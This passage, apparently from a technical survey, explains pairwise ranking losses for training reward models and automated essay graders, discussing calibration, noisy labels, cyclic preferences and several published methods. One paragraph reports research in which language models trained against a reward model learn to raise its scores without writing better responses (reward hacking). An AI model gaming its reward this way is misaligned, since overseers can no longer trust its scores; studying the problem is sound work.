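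For a grader, the question corresponds to the search query. A curve that depends on the question but not on the answer can correct for difficulty without reordering the answers to that question. When there are too few labels to fit such a curve, a developer can score several essays of known level for each question and subtract the average error from the scores for that question. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 levels, the average over four essays is still uncertain by about 0.25, enough to change the marks of essays near a boundary.

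### Choosing the weight

Published weights are hard to transfer between systems because they depend on whether the code sums or averages each loss. Bai and colleagues multiplied the ranking loss by α and cross-entropy by 1 − α. They tried 13 values of α from 0.001 to 0.999 on the public datasets and used 0.001 for YouTube. They summed cross-entropy over all the items in a list but averaged the ranking loss over the clicked items. With 20 items in a list, code that averages cross-entropy instead would need an α of about 0.00005 to give the same balance as their 0.001.

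Comparing gradients gives a better starting point for λ. A developer can measure the size of each loss's gradient on the same scores and choose λ so that the pairwise part is, say, a tenth of the other. The gradients should be measured on a partly trained model, because their balance changes as predictions improve. Changing the temperature, the batch size or the method of averaging pairs can also change the balance.

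Choosing λ requires held-out labels. A developer can train with λ = 0 and with several values a factor of about three apart, then record each run's scale error and pairwise accuracy within questions. For a grader, it makes sense to set the largest acceptable scale error first and then choose the model with the highest pairwise accuracy within that limit, because choosing by pairwise accuracy alone would favour values of λ that distort the scale. Repeating the runs with different random seeds shows whether a difference is larger than chance.

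If no value of λ improves pairwise accuracy over λ = 0, the pairwise loss can be left out. If accuracy improves but the scores fit the scale less well, a curve fitted on separate labelled data may correct them, and it is best to compare the models after that correction. On Allegro's data, raising the ranking weight from 0.001 to 0.1 left calibration error between 0.038 and 0.039, while adding information about the search reduced the separately calibrated ranker's error to 0.002. When scale errors differ mainly between questions, correcting each question separately is likely to help more than tuning the weight further.

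## Training reward models

A reward model's score, unlike a grader's mark, goes to another program, which uses it to choose responses or to train a language model. That use determines how much information the score must contain.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already follows instructions. At each position in a text, the language model computes a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text so far, and a final layer turns this list into probabilities for the next word. The developer replaces the final layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model reads a prompt followed by a response, and the score is

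s = w·h + b

where h is the representation at the last position, w is a list of learned weights and b is the bias term. The pairwise logistic loss then trains w together with the rest of the network.

### Which uses need order, gaps or a level

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Its scores only need to rank responses to the same prompt correctly.

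Reinforcement learning also needs gaps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average score − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the original language model. The objective is highest when each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(s/λ). If three responses start out equally likely and λ = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. Scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 have the same order but lead to 7, 44 and 49 per cent. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change these probabilities, and doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ, which developers tune anyway. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores do affect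 the probabilities, but pairwise accuracy does not measure them.

A language model can also have a high average score but a poor win rate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that maximising the score can conflict with satisfying preferences even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. For example, suppose one language model always writes responses that score 1, while another writes responses that score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has twice the average score but wins only 42 per cent of comparisons with the first.

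Pairwise comparisons do not determine how high a score must be for an answer to be acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore calls for an extra calibration step in systems that use the score to block unsafe answers.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect the missing information during annotation by letting annotators reject both responses. Rejection counts as a third option with a score of 0, so

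P(response 1 chosen) = e^(s₁) / (1 + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

and the probability of rejecting both is 1 divided by the same sum. A positive score now means that an annotator would more often accept the response than reject it. This works like the anchor items used in web search, except that annotators decide where the zero lies, and they can be stricter on a factual question than on a request for a story.

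Rho and Lee tested the method in a small simulation, in which a language model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier served as the annotator. The system wrongly accepted 104 responses with one response per prompt and 210 with best-of-32 sampling, although best-of-32 sampling raised average quality. On a hard prompt, each extra bad response is another one the reward model might overrate, and best-of-n sampling then picks the overrated response.

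The remedy is to raise the cut-off as the number of responses, n, grows. If F(t) is the share of scores at or below t on hard prompts, all n responses score at or below t with probability F(t)ⁿ. Solving F(t)ⁿ = F(0) gives a cut-off that accepts at least one of n responses only as often as a cut-off of 0 accepts a single response. This cut-off rose from 0.26 for 4 responses to 0.75 for 32. With two batches of 16 and these cut-offs, wrong acceptances fell to 63. However, this fall and the reported rise in precision from 88.0 to 94.3 per cent imply that the system also accepted about a third fewer good responses.

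### Order consistency and a classifier alternative

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for choosing responses needs only what they call order consistency. With s for true scores and ŝ for predicted ones, the condition for any two responses is

(ŝ₁ − ŝ₂)(s₁ − s₂) > 0

Any strictly increasing function of the true score satisfies this. The argument applies to best-of-n sampling, but not to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the sizes of the gaps between scores affect the result.

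Sparse comparisons can train such a model because all responses share one scoring function. Fang and colleagues note that, for this reason, the comparisons for different prompts don't need to connect. Sun and colleagues add that, to learn the score gaps, the paired responses should be fairly close in quality. Win probabilities of 99 and 99.9 per cent correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, so for very unequal pairs a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap.

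Developers never see the true order, only annotators' choices. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with the annotations also tends to agree with the true order, but their bound is loose. If the model matches 99.5 per cent of annotations and annotators are at least 97.3 per cent accurate on every pair, the bound guarantees only that the model orders 70 per cent of pairs correctly. Real annotators are much less accurate than that, so the evidence that the approach works in practice comes from experiments.

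If order is all that matters, a simpler method may do. Sun and colleagues label every winning response 1 and every losing response 0, discard the pairing and train an ordinary classifier. Its log-odds become the score. With s₁ for the winner and s₂ for the loser, a comparison contributes

−ln σ(s₁) − ln σ(−s₂)

The pairwise loss depends only on s₁ − s₂, but the classification loss pushes the winner's score above 0 and the loser's below it. If the classifier gets both right, the pair must be in the right order. The labels are crude, because a poor response gets a 1 if it beat a worse one, and a good response gets a 0 if it lost to an excellent one. The classifier therefore estimates the log-odds of beating a typical opponent. For three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2 that meet equally often, the best classifier scores are −1.42, 0 and 1.42, which have the right order but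 wider gaps. One advantage of this approach is that it works with any classification method, including decision trees.

The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used responses from six language models to prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They varied how they paired the responses, how many annotations they used and how many labels were wrong, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. To reduce computation, they trained small reward models on fixed representations of the text instead of retraining whole language models. An existing reward model simulated the annotator, labelling each pair correctly with probability σ(β × true gap). Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 per cent. The same model then scored the response that each trained reward model picked out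 of 500.

Bradley-Terry training gave the best results when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers lost less quality. In tests with β = 1, they also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 annotations. They seem to have been less affected by noisy data. A mismatch between the Bradley-Terry formula and the annotators can't explain their advantage, because the simulated labels followed the formula exactly.

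Human labels are often that noisy, so the classifier is worth trying for best-of-n sampling. The experiments provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because picking the best of 500 responses does not test the gaps between scores. They also don't show whether the advantage remains when training updates the whole language model.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Neither loss requires both responses to answer the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues also tried pairs from different prompts, in which the preferred response is the one that better answers its own prompt.

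They argue that two responses from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and that annotators make most mistakes on such pairs. If the true scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/β, annotators label 67 per cent of pairs correctly. If the standard deviation is about three times as large, they label 84 per cent correctly. Responses to different prompts tend to lie further apart because the prompts' average scores also differ. The researchers prove that this makes labels more accurate for comparisons across prompts, provided that the scores for each prompt have a symmetric distribution with one peak and that annotators' accuracy rises with the gap between scores at a diminishing rate.

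In the experiments, training on 40,000 cross-prompt pairs led to better choices than training on the same number of same-prompt pairs. To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. With middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. With best-and-worst pairs, cross-prompt comparisons helped much less but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so cross-prompt comparisons probably help about as much on ordinary datasets as they did on the middle-ranked one.

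A serious limitation is that the annotator was a reward model, which can score any response. A human annotator would have to judge whether a poem is better as a poem than a tax explanation is as an explanation, and might do so unreliably. If the annotating model had learned only from same-prompt comparisons, some of the large score gaps could reflect the prompt instead of the response. The results show that cross-prompt pairs help one model reproduce another's scores, but the method still needs a test with human annotators.

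### Responses with similar representations

Pairs of nearly equal quality suffer from noisy labels. Pairs that merely look alike have a different problem, even when the label is certain. Imagine two programs that are identical except for one fatal bug. The reward model's representations of them, h₁ and h₂, will be very similar. Since the bias cancels, the score gap is d = w·(h₁ − h₂), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w has length

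(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The first factor depends on how wrong the model is, and the second is the distance between the representations. Suppose the model scores two pairs in the wrong order, each by a gap of 1, so the first factor is 0.731 for both, and the distances are 2 and 20. The second pair's update to w is ten times as large. It corrects the pair's gap a hundred times as fast, because the change in w is multiplied by h₁ − h₂ again when the model recomputes the gap.

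Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *When Distance Distracts* and extend it to the rest of the network, where the distance gives only an upper limit on the gradient. Among pairs with nearly equal score gaps, they found that the gradient still grew with distance. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients, while safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart.

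Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's mean. Training treats the whole weight as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing the distances.

| Model and training data | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
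|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 74.7 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent. The paper prints 75.24 as the second row's plain average, but that row's four category scores average 74.70. The gains are largest in reasoning, as the explanation predicts. In a separate test on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark where the reward model picks from four responses, one model's accuracy rose from 30.1 to 34.2 per cent. On a third benchmark, PPE, the gain was only half a point.

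Unlike a weight based on the strength of preference, NormBT's weight doesn't depend on which response won. If ten annotators judge the same pair, NormBT multiplies all ten votes by the same number, so the score gap that minimises the loss still matches their votes. In principle, the weight therefore changes how quickly the model learns each pair without distorting the probabilities. It could still do harm if many pairs of similar responses have unreliable labels, because it would give those mistakes more weight too. Without the running average, accuracy fell to 67.8 per cent, well below the plain loss, and measuring distance by the angle between representations gave 71.9 per cent.

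### Adding ratings and quality levels

Some datasets include separate ratings of each response for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues use such ratings alongside ordinary comparisons by putting two output layers on one language model. One produces a Bradley-Terry score and the other predicts the ratings. Training minimises the sum of the pairwise logistic loss on the scores and the squared error on the predicted ratings. The comparisons and ratings can come from different datasets.

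The researchers tested Gemma 2B with 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 rated responses, and again with 40,000 and 20,000. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for each output layer, trained alone or jointly.

| Data | Comparison layer alone | Comparison layer, joint | Ratings layer alone | Ratings layer, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger datasets | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Smaller datasets | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |

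With Mistral 7B and the smaller datasets, joint training raised the ratings layer's score from 66.0 to 79.9. Both layers benefit from the shared representation, but the jointly trained models also had more training data than either model trained alone. Extra data also complicates the paper's most striking result, in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8. Both trained on the same 20,000 rated responses, but the smaller model also trained on 40,000 comparisons.

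Joint training also made the scores harder to exploit. In reward hacking, a language model learns to get higher scores without writing better responses. Zhang and colleagues trained language models against several reward models and used a separate, larger reward model to score the results. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the larger model's scores rose slowly and then fell while the ordinary model's own scores kept climbing. With the joint model, both sets of scores kept rising. The researchers suggest this is because a response has to do well on several qualities to get a high rating, so a single trick is less effective. On prompts unlike the training data, training with the ordinary reward model built from Mistral 7B showed no clear hacking, though the joint model still did better.

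*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The method, called OPRM, reads these from the probabilities that a language model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next output. The loss is the negative log-probability that the preferred response has the higher rating:

L = −ln Σₖ p₁(k) × P(rating 2 < k)

where p₁(k) is the probability that the preferred response has rating k. Suppose the preferred response is equally likely to be a 7 or an 8, and the other a 6 or a 7. The preferred one is higher with probability 0.75, and there is a 0.25 chance of a tie. The loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. The loss treats equal ratings as a failure, so it keeps pushing the two distributions apart until they no longer overlap.

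Ratings of 9 and 8 satisfy the loss as well as ratings of 2 and 1, so a scale from 1 to 9 doesn't by itself give the numbers an absolute meaning. The researchers therefore add labels for absolute quality and train the model to rate bad responses 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. A loss that only checked for the right range would not distinguish between ratings within it, so they widen the permitted combinations of ratings so that training keeps raising the preferred response's rating and lowering the other's.

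The quality labels mainly improved the level of the scores. In a 32-billion-parameter model, they cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent, while average accuracy over four benchmarks hardly changed, from 74.2 to 73.9 per cent. The paper reports gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models, but the same language model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss did only 1.1 to 2.1 per cent worse than OPRM. Much of the advantage therefore came from the language model and the data. For a developer who needs a cut-off, the better reason to use OPRM is its meaningful scale, which depends on having the quality labels.

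### The losses behind leading published models

Many of the strongest published reward models still use a Bradley-Terry loss, and their developers try to improve the data or the surrounding method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists Skywork-Reward, InternLM2-Reward and HelpSteer2-Preference among these models. The main alternative is a generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score or names a winner. Recent versions learn through reinforcement learning to reason about their judgements.

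DeepSeek compared several designs at 27 billion parameters, and the same paper reproduces the results. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.6 per cent, a model that reads both responses together scored 69.0, and a generative model trained with reinforcement learning scored 69.9. Results varied widely by benchmark. The Bradley-Terry model was the best of DeepSeek's models on both parts of PPE and the worst on the other two benchmarks, RewardBench and RMB. It needs far less computation per response than the generative model because it doesn't write a critique.

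A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a training method works well. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.8 on RewardBench but averaged 57.8 on the other three tests. The paper also reports an average that excludes RewardBench, because some training datasets contain material from that benchmark.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A more basic objection to Bradley-Terry reward models is that a single score cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of win probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. For example, if A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time.

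If A beats C only 73 per cent of the time, the condition fails, but the order A, B, C is still clear. Representing the order alone requires a weaker condition. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some score can represent the preferences if and only if they are transitive, meaning that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. If the preferences form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them.

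Preferences can be circular when pooled across annotators, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority. One person can also have circular preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons, for example when someone picks the more accurate response if the difference in accuracy is large and the shorter one otherwise.

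One alternative is to give the model both responses together, but comparing every pair among K responses then takes on the order of K² runs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids this by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the log-odds that one beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70 per cent of the time, if the constant of proportionality is 1.

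This model has trouble representing a fourth response that beats the other three. The arrows for those three would all have to lie within a half-turn on the same side of the fourth, but they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle whose members cannot all lose to another response. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score gap to the circular term, so a response with a high enough score can beat every member of a cycle.

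| Model | RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | RewardBench 2, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| Arrows, better of two sizes | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid, better of two sizes | 57.63 | 70.95 |

With the larger language model, the single score did as well as the arrows, and the hybrid gained less than a point. This supports the usual defence of Bradley-Terry models, that one score is often enough. However, RewardBench 2 mostly tests picking the best of four responses when the right answer is known, so it contains few if any cycles and can't be used to measure what a single score loses when cycles occur. On the researchers' artificial data, which had cycles built in, the hybrid learned faster than the arrows and ended up more accurate.

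Representing a cycle also leaves the developer with no best response to pick. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains a language model towards behaviour that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that means giving each of the three responses a third of the time. This is a reasonable way to handle real disagreement between people, but it doesn't produce a score that can be compared with a cut-off.

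Scores can also be wrong even when the preferences contain no cycles. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a steady preference for familiar formats or short answers can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, even if annotators would choose differently after careful thought.

The objection applies to direct comparisons. Pairs that a developer forms from one ordinal label per item cannot contain a cycle, because the levels are ordered. With several labels per item, cycles can return. Suppose three answers are graded on accuracy, clarity and detail, and the first gets levels 2, 1, 0, the second 1, 0, 2 and the third 0, 2, 1. If the answer that is ahead on more dimensions wins, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Adding up the levels instead makes all three tie at 3. Applying the loss to each dimension separately, as *REC-CBM* does,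 avoids the cycle and keeps the differences.

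## Grading student work

A grader's scores become students' marks, so they have to be accurate as well as correctly ordered. Developers have combined pairwise comparisons with marks in several ways, and the reported gains depend heavily on whether the comparisons contain information that the marks lack.

### From peer grading to a ranking loss

Online courses often have more than 20,000 students, far too many for teachers to mark their essays, so some courses ask students to mark one another. Students bring different standards to this task, and one student's B+ may be another's A−. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, therefore used only the order in which each student placed the work and calculated grades from these orderings. One of their methods is a Bradley-Terry model with a reliability η for each grader:

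P(grader places i above j) = σ(η(sᵢ − sⱼ))

When two projects' scores differ by 1, a grader with reliability 2 agrees with the scores 88 per cent of the time, and one with reliability 0.1 agrees only 52 per cent of the time. The choices of a nearly random grader therefore have little effect on the grades. The algorithm ignores ties and alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the reliabilities. It also adds s²/18 to the loss for each project with score s, which stops a project that won every comparison from getting an infinite score.

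The researchers tested their methods in a class of about 170 students, who produced 44 group projects. Students marked posters and reports from 1 to 10, and the ordinal methods used only the order of each student's marks. Most methods, whether they used marks or orderings, put 20 to 30 per cent of pairs in a different order from the staff's final grades, compared with 50 per cent for random ordering. Rankings based on one teaching assistant's mark per project differed from the final grades on about 22 per cent of pairs, although the staff had used the assistants' marks to set those grades. Assistants' rankings of the reports differed from one another on 34 per cent of pairs.

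Raman and Joachims found no evidence that grades got worse when they discarded the marks and kept only the order. With so few projects, the uncertainty was large enough that they could have missed a moderate difference. They also expressed grades as percentile ranks, which suit a course graded on a curve but don't show whether the whole class deserved to pass.

Later researchers turned ranking into an extra loss for models that learn from marks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Use of BERT for Automated Essay Scoring*, trained BERT, an early language model, on ASAP, a collection of nearly 13,000 school essays in eight sets, each with its own question. To squared error they added a margin ranking loss over all pairs in a batch of 32. With the margin set to 0, as in their tests, a pair contributes

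- max(0, sⱼ − sᵢ) if essay i has the higher mark
- |sᵢ − sⱼ| if the marks are equal

Unlike a Bradley-Terry loss, this margin ranking loss is zero for any correctly ordered pair, however close the scores are. Scores that equal the marks therefore minimise both the ranking loss and squared error. But the ranking loss is also zero when every essay has the same score, so it cannot on its own train a grader. It also pulls together the scores of essays with equal marks, even if one essay is better.

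The measured benefit is small. Wang and colleagues added a pairwise ranking loss and another loss that compares the whole batch of scores with the marks, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) rose from 0.788 to 0.790. Chakravarty (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context*, tested the ranking loss separately, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for squared error. Average QWK rose from 0.7836 to 0.7881, but results improved on four essay sets and worsened on the other four. Adding the essay question to the model's input then raised the average to 0.8079, a gain more than four times as large.

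### Rubric levels before the grade

A teacher who doubts an automatic mark needs to know how the model arrived at it. *REC-CBM* is a concept bottleneck model, so it first predicts qualities that people can check, in this case rubric dimensions such as factual correctness and clarity, and then calculates the mark from those predictions alone.

The model takes the question, the answer and any reference answer as input. For each dimension, it learns which words to weight most heavily, and a classifier turns the weighted representation into a probability for each level. The score is the expected level, so on a rubric with levels 1 to 3 it lies between 1 and 3. The pairwise logistic loss compares these scores across the answers in a batch, separately for each dimension. A batch of 8 answers gives at most 21 pairs per dimension on a three-level rubric and 25 on a five-level one.

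Training has two stages. The rubric stage minimises

Σₖ Cₖ + λ × (average of Rₖ)

where Cₖ is the cross-entropy on dimension k and Rₖ is its pairwise loss. The formula adds up the cross-entropies but averages the pairwise losses, so with eight dimensions each pairwise loss has only an eighth of the weight that λ suggests. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1, and their chosen settings for different models and datasets ranged from 0.2 to 1. Per dimension, that is a weight of 0.025 to 0.125. In the earlier two-level example of the conflict between cross-entropy and a pairwise loss on bounded scores, a weight of 0.1 moved an uncertain essay only from 0.5 to 0.485. The distortion should therefore be small here, but so should the influence of the ranking loss.

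The grade stage freezes everything that the rubric stage has learned, so training on grades cannot change what the rubric scores mean. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and treats each as a noisy measurement. If dimensions were unrelated, it would multiply each score by

v / (v + n)

where v is the variance of the true values and n is the variance of the noise. When the two are equal, the score shrinks by half. The full version also uses related dimensions to correct one another. A linear classifier then calculates the grade from the corrected scores. Because this classifier learns from the scores it will actually receive, it can compensate for gaps that are uniformly too wide. A teacher who reads the rubric scores directly has no such protection.

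The researchers used three datasets.

| Dataset | Work graded | Items | Rubric | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler | Short answers in computer science | 2,273 | 8 dimensions, 3 levels | 6 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Essays | 17,292 | 8 dimensions, 5 levels | 6 |
| MOCHA | Answers about a reading passage | 31,069 | 7 dimensions, 3 levels | 5 |

The datasets came with grades but no rubric levels. Three experts wrote the rubrics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed a level for every answer on every dimension, and the experts reviewed the proposals and settled inconsistent cases by discussion and majority vote. This made it feasible to label about 50,000 items, but experts may accept a proposed level they would not have chosen themselves.

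The AI models also had instructions to choose the lower level when an answer fell between two. An answer just below a boundary is therefore ranked below every answer at the next level up, even one that is barely better. The pairwise loss gives these doubtful pairs the same weight as clear ones.

### What the ranking loss adds to REC-CBM

The main results use macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. A grade's F1 is high only if the model finds most of the work that deserves that grade and seldom gives it to other work. The table compares three graders built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

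| Model | Mohler | ASAP 2.0 | MOCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on grades only | 0.563 | 0.526 | 0.514 |
| Plain concept model | 0.558 | 0.526 | 0.513 |
| REC-CBM | 0.570 | 0.545 | 0.530 |

REC-CBM improves on the plain concept model by 0.012 to 0.019. Its gains on the rubric levels are mostly larger, with F1 rising from 0.651 to 0.686 on Mohler, from 0.561 to 0.607 on ASAP 2.0 and from 0.603 to 0.617 on MOCHA. The Mohler test set has only about 227 answers. At REC-CBM's accuracy of 75 per cent, the sampling error is about 3 points, so the smallest gain is weak evidence.

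In 12 of 15 cases, across five language models and three datasets, REC-CBM had a higher grade F1 than the corresponding model trained only on grades. (The paper's text gives the count as 11, but its results show 12.) Adding a rubric-based explanation therefore usually did not lower F1. However, F1 treats a mark one grade too high the same as one four grades too high, so it cannot show whether a loss based on order reduces large errors, which is a main reason to use one.

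These gains combine the effects of the ranking loss, the separate word weights for each dimension and the error correction. Removing only the ranking loss lowered grade accuracy slightly, and removing the separate word weights lowered it more.

Removing both components cut grade accuracy on MOCHA by nearly half. The researchers take this as evidence that the ranking loss is essential when a rubric has few levels. But the plain concept model, which has neither component and no error correction, still reaches an F1 of 0.513 on MOCHA with RoBERTa. The drop therefore seems to come from applying the error correction to the plain encoder's scores. Either component is enough to prevent it, so the result is stronger evidence that the correction is fragile than that the ranking loss is valuable.

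Another experiment suggests how much the grade could improve with better rubric scores. The researchers replaced the predicted rubric levels with the correct ones. Correcting all eight levels on ASAP 2.0 raised grade accuracy from 64 to about 70 per cent. Using wrong levels lowered it to about 30 per cent, so the grade does depend on the rubric scores. The classifier had learned from predicted scores instead of exact labels, which may have limited the gain. Still, the ranking loss can affect the grade only through the rubric scores, and correcting them all added only about 6 points.

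### Questions and dimensions that the loss mixes up

The pair rule in *REC-CBM* allows answers to different questions to be compared, so a model can lower the pairwise loss by learning which questions usually receive high levels. The same shortcut also lowers the cross-entropy loss. Comparing answers to the same question would counteract it, but such pairs are rare in random batches of 8 drawn from many questions.

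The reported accuracy and F1 pool all the questions, so they do not show how much the model relies on this shortcut. One could test this directly by training one model on random batches and another on batches of answers to a single question, then comparing how well each orders new answers to the same question.

In the abstract, the researchers also credit the pairwise loss with preserving the ranking among rubric dimensions, which it cannot do. In a case study, a student's answer to the question "What is a linked list?" receives 2.91 for readability, 2.86 for terminology, 2.75 for factual correctness, 2.28 for coverage and 1.81 for elaboration, and they present this order as the structure that the loss enforces.

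The pairwise loss compares different answers on the same dimension, such as readability, and never compares one dimension with another. If training lowered every answer's readability score by 0.5, readability would drop from first to third in this list, but the pairwise loss would not change. Cross-entropy determines the order between dimensions because it compares each prediction with its own label. Teachers who want to tell a student which aspect of an answer is weakest therefore depend on cross-entropy, and the accuracy of the rubric labels matters more to them than the ranking loss.

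### Ranking first and scoring second

REC-CBM uses the ranking loss and cross-entropy together. In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) separate ranking from scoring and ask whether a model learns to score essays better if it has first learned to rank them. They used 3,911 essays by English learners, marked from 1 to 5 in half-point steps for grammar, vocabulary and syntax.

In the ranking stage, the researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of essays, using the pairwise logistic loss. They formed the pairs from the essays' marks, aiming for a difference of at least 1 mark within each pair and about five comparisons per essay. The dataset does not identify the essay questions, so they could not pair only essays on the same question. They then replaced the layer that produced the ranking score with a new one and trained the model to predict the marks. The baseline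 skipped the ranking stage.

They tested eight versions of the method. Half kept only the adjusted language model from the ranking stage, while the other half also gave the scoring layer a fixed representation of each essay from that stage. The versions also used either about 3,000 or about 6,000 pairs, and the ranking stage made either one pass through the pairs or up to ten. Each version ran on five test folds for each trait. The table gives average QWK.

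| Training | Grammar | Vocabulary | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| Average of the eight versions | 0.666 | 0.602 | 0.635 |
| Best version for each trait | 0.682 | 0.620 | 0.650 |

Only 4 of the 24 averages, each for one version on one trait, were above the baseline, and the largest gain was 0.006. The version that did best on syntax was not the best on either of the other two traits. The version with the highest average across all three traits scored 0.645, against 0.647 for the baseline.

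The researchers also report that ranking first beat the baseline in 11 of 15 runs. That count uses whichever of the eight versions had the highest test score in each run, which nobody can know before testing. If all nine systems were equally good and varied independently, the baseline would come first in one run in nine, and some version would beat it in about 13 of 15 runs. The versions are related, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that 11 wins are not evidence of an improvement. The version with the best overall average beat the baseline in 7 of 15 runs.

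Better ranking did not lead to better scoring either. Across 120 runs, pairwise accuracy after the ranking stage correlated at only 0.05 with the final QWK. Within each trait the correlation was slightly negative, from −0.06 to −0.23. Hallaç and Oğul suggest that their ways of passing information between the stages may lose what the model learned about ranking. Another possible explanation is that most pairs differed by at least two half steps, so a model could rank them well without learning the finer distinctions that determine many marks.

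A short ranking stage did better than a long one. With the smaller set of pairs, stopping after one pass raised the final QWK by an average of 0.010 or 0.017, depending on how the method passed information on. With the larger set, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. A little ranking may give the model a useful starting point, while more may adapt it too closely to a task it will no longer perform.

The ranking stage also had no new information, because the researchers derived every pair from the same marks that the scoring stage used. The result gives reason to doubt that turning existing labels into pairs helps much, but comparisons that people make independently of the marks could still help.

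### Comparisons by a language model

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) needs no graded essays because it uses a language model to judge which of two essays is better. They gave the model the essay question, a rubric and both essays, and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing one or declaring a tie. They showed each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts, like ties, as half a win for each essay.

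They then trained RankNet on 5,000 of these comparisons with the pairwise logistic loss. An existing text model turned each essay into a list of numbers, and a small network turned that list into a score. Because all essays share the network, RankNet outperformed both an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and Elo ratings at every number of comparisons from 50 to 10,000. Average QWK was 0.629 for new ASAP essays that the language model had never compared and 0.630 for essays included in the comparisons. On TOEFL11, a collection of essays by people taking an English test, it was 0.641 for new essays and 0.658 for included ones.

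The table compares LCES with asking the same language model for a mark directly and with asking it for a mark on each trait and combining those marks. Each figure is the average QWK over eight essay questions.

| Language model | ASAP: direct | ASAP: by trait | ASAP: LCES | TOEFL11: direct | TOEFL11: by trait | TOEFL11: LCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
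| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.635 | 0.170 | 0.373 | 0.608 |
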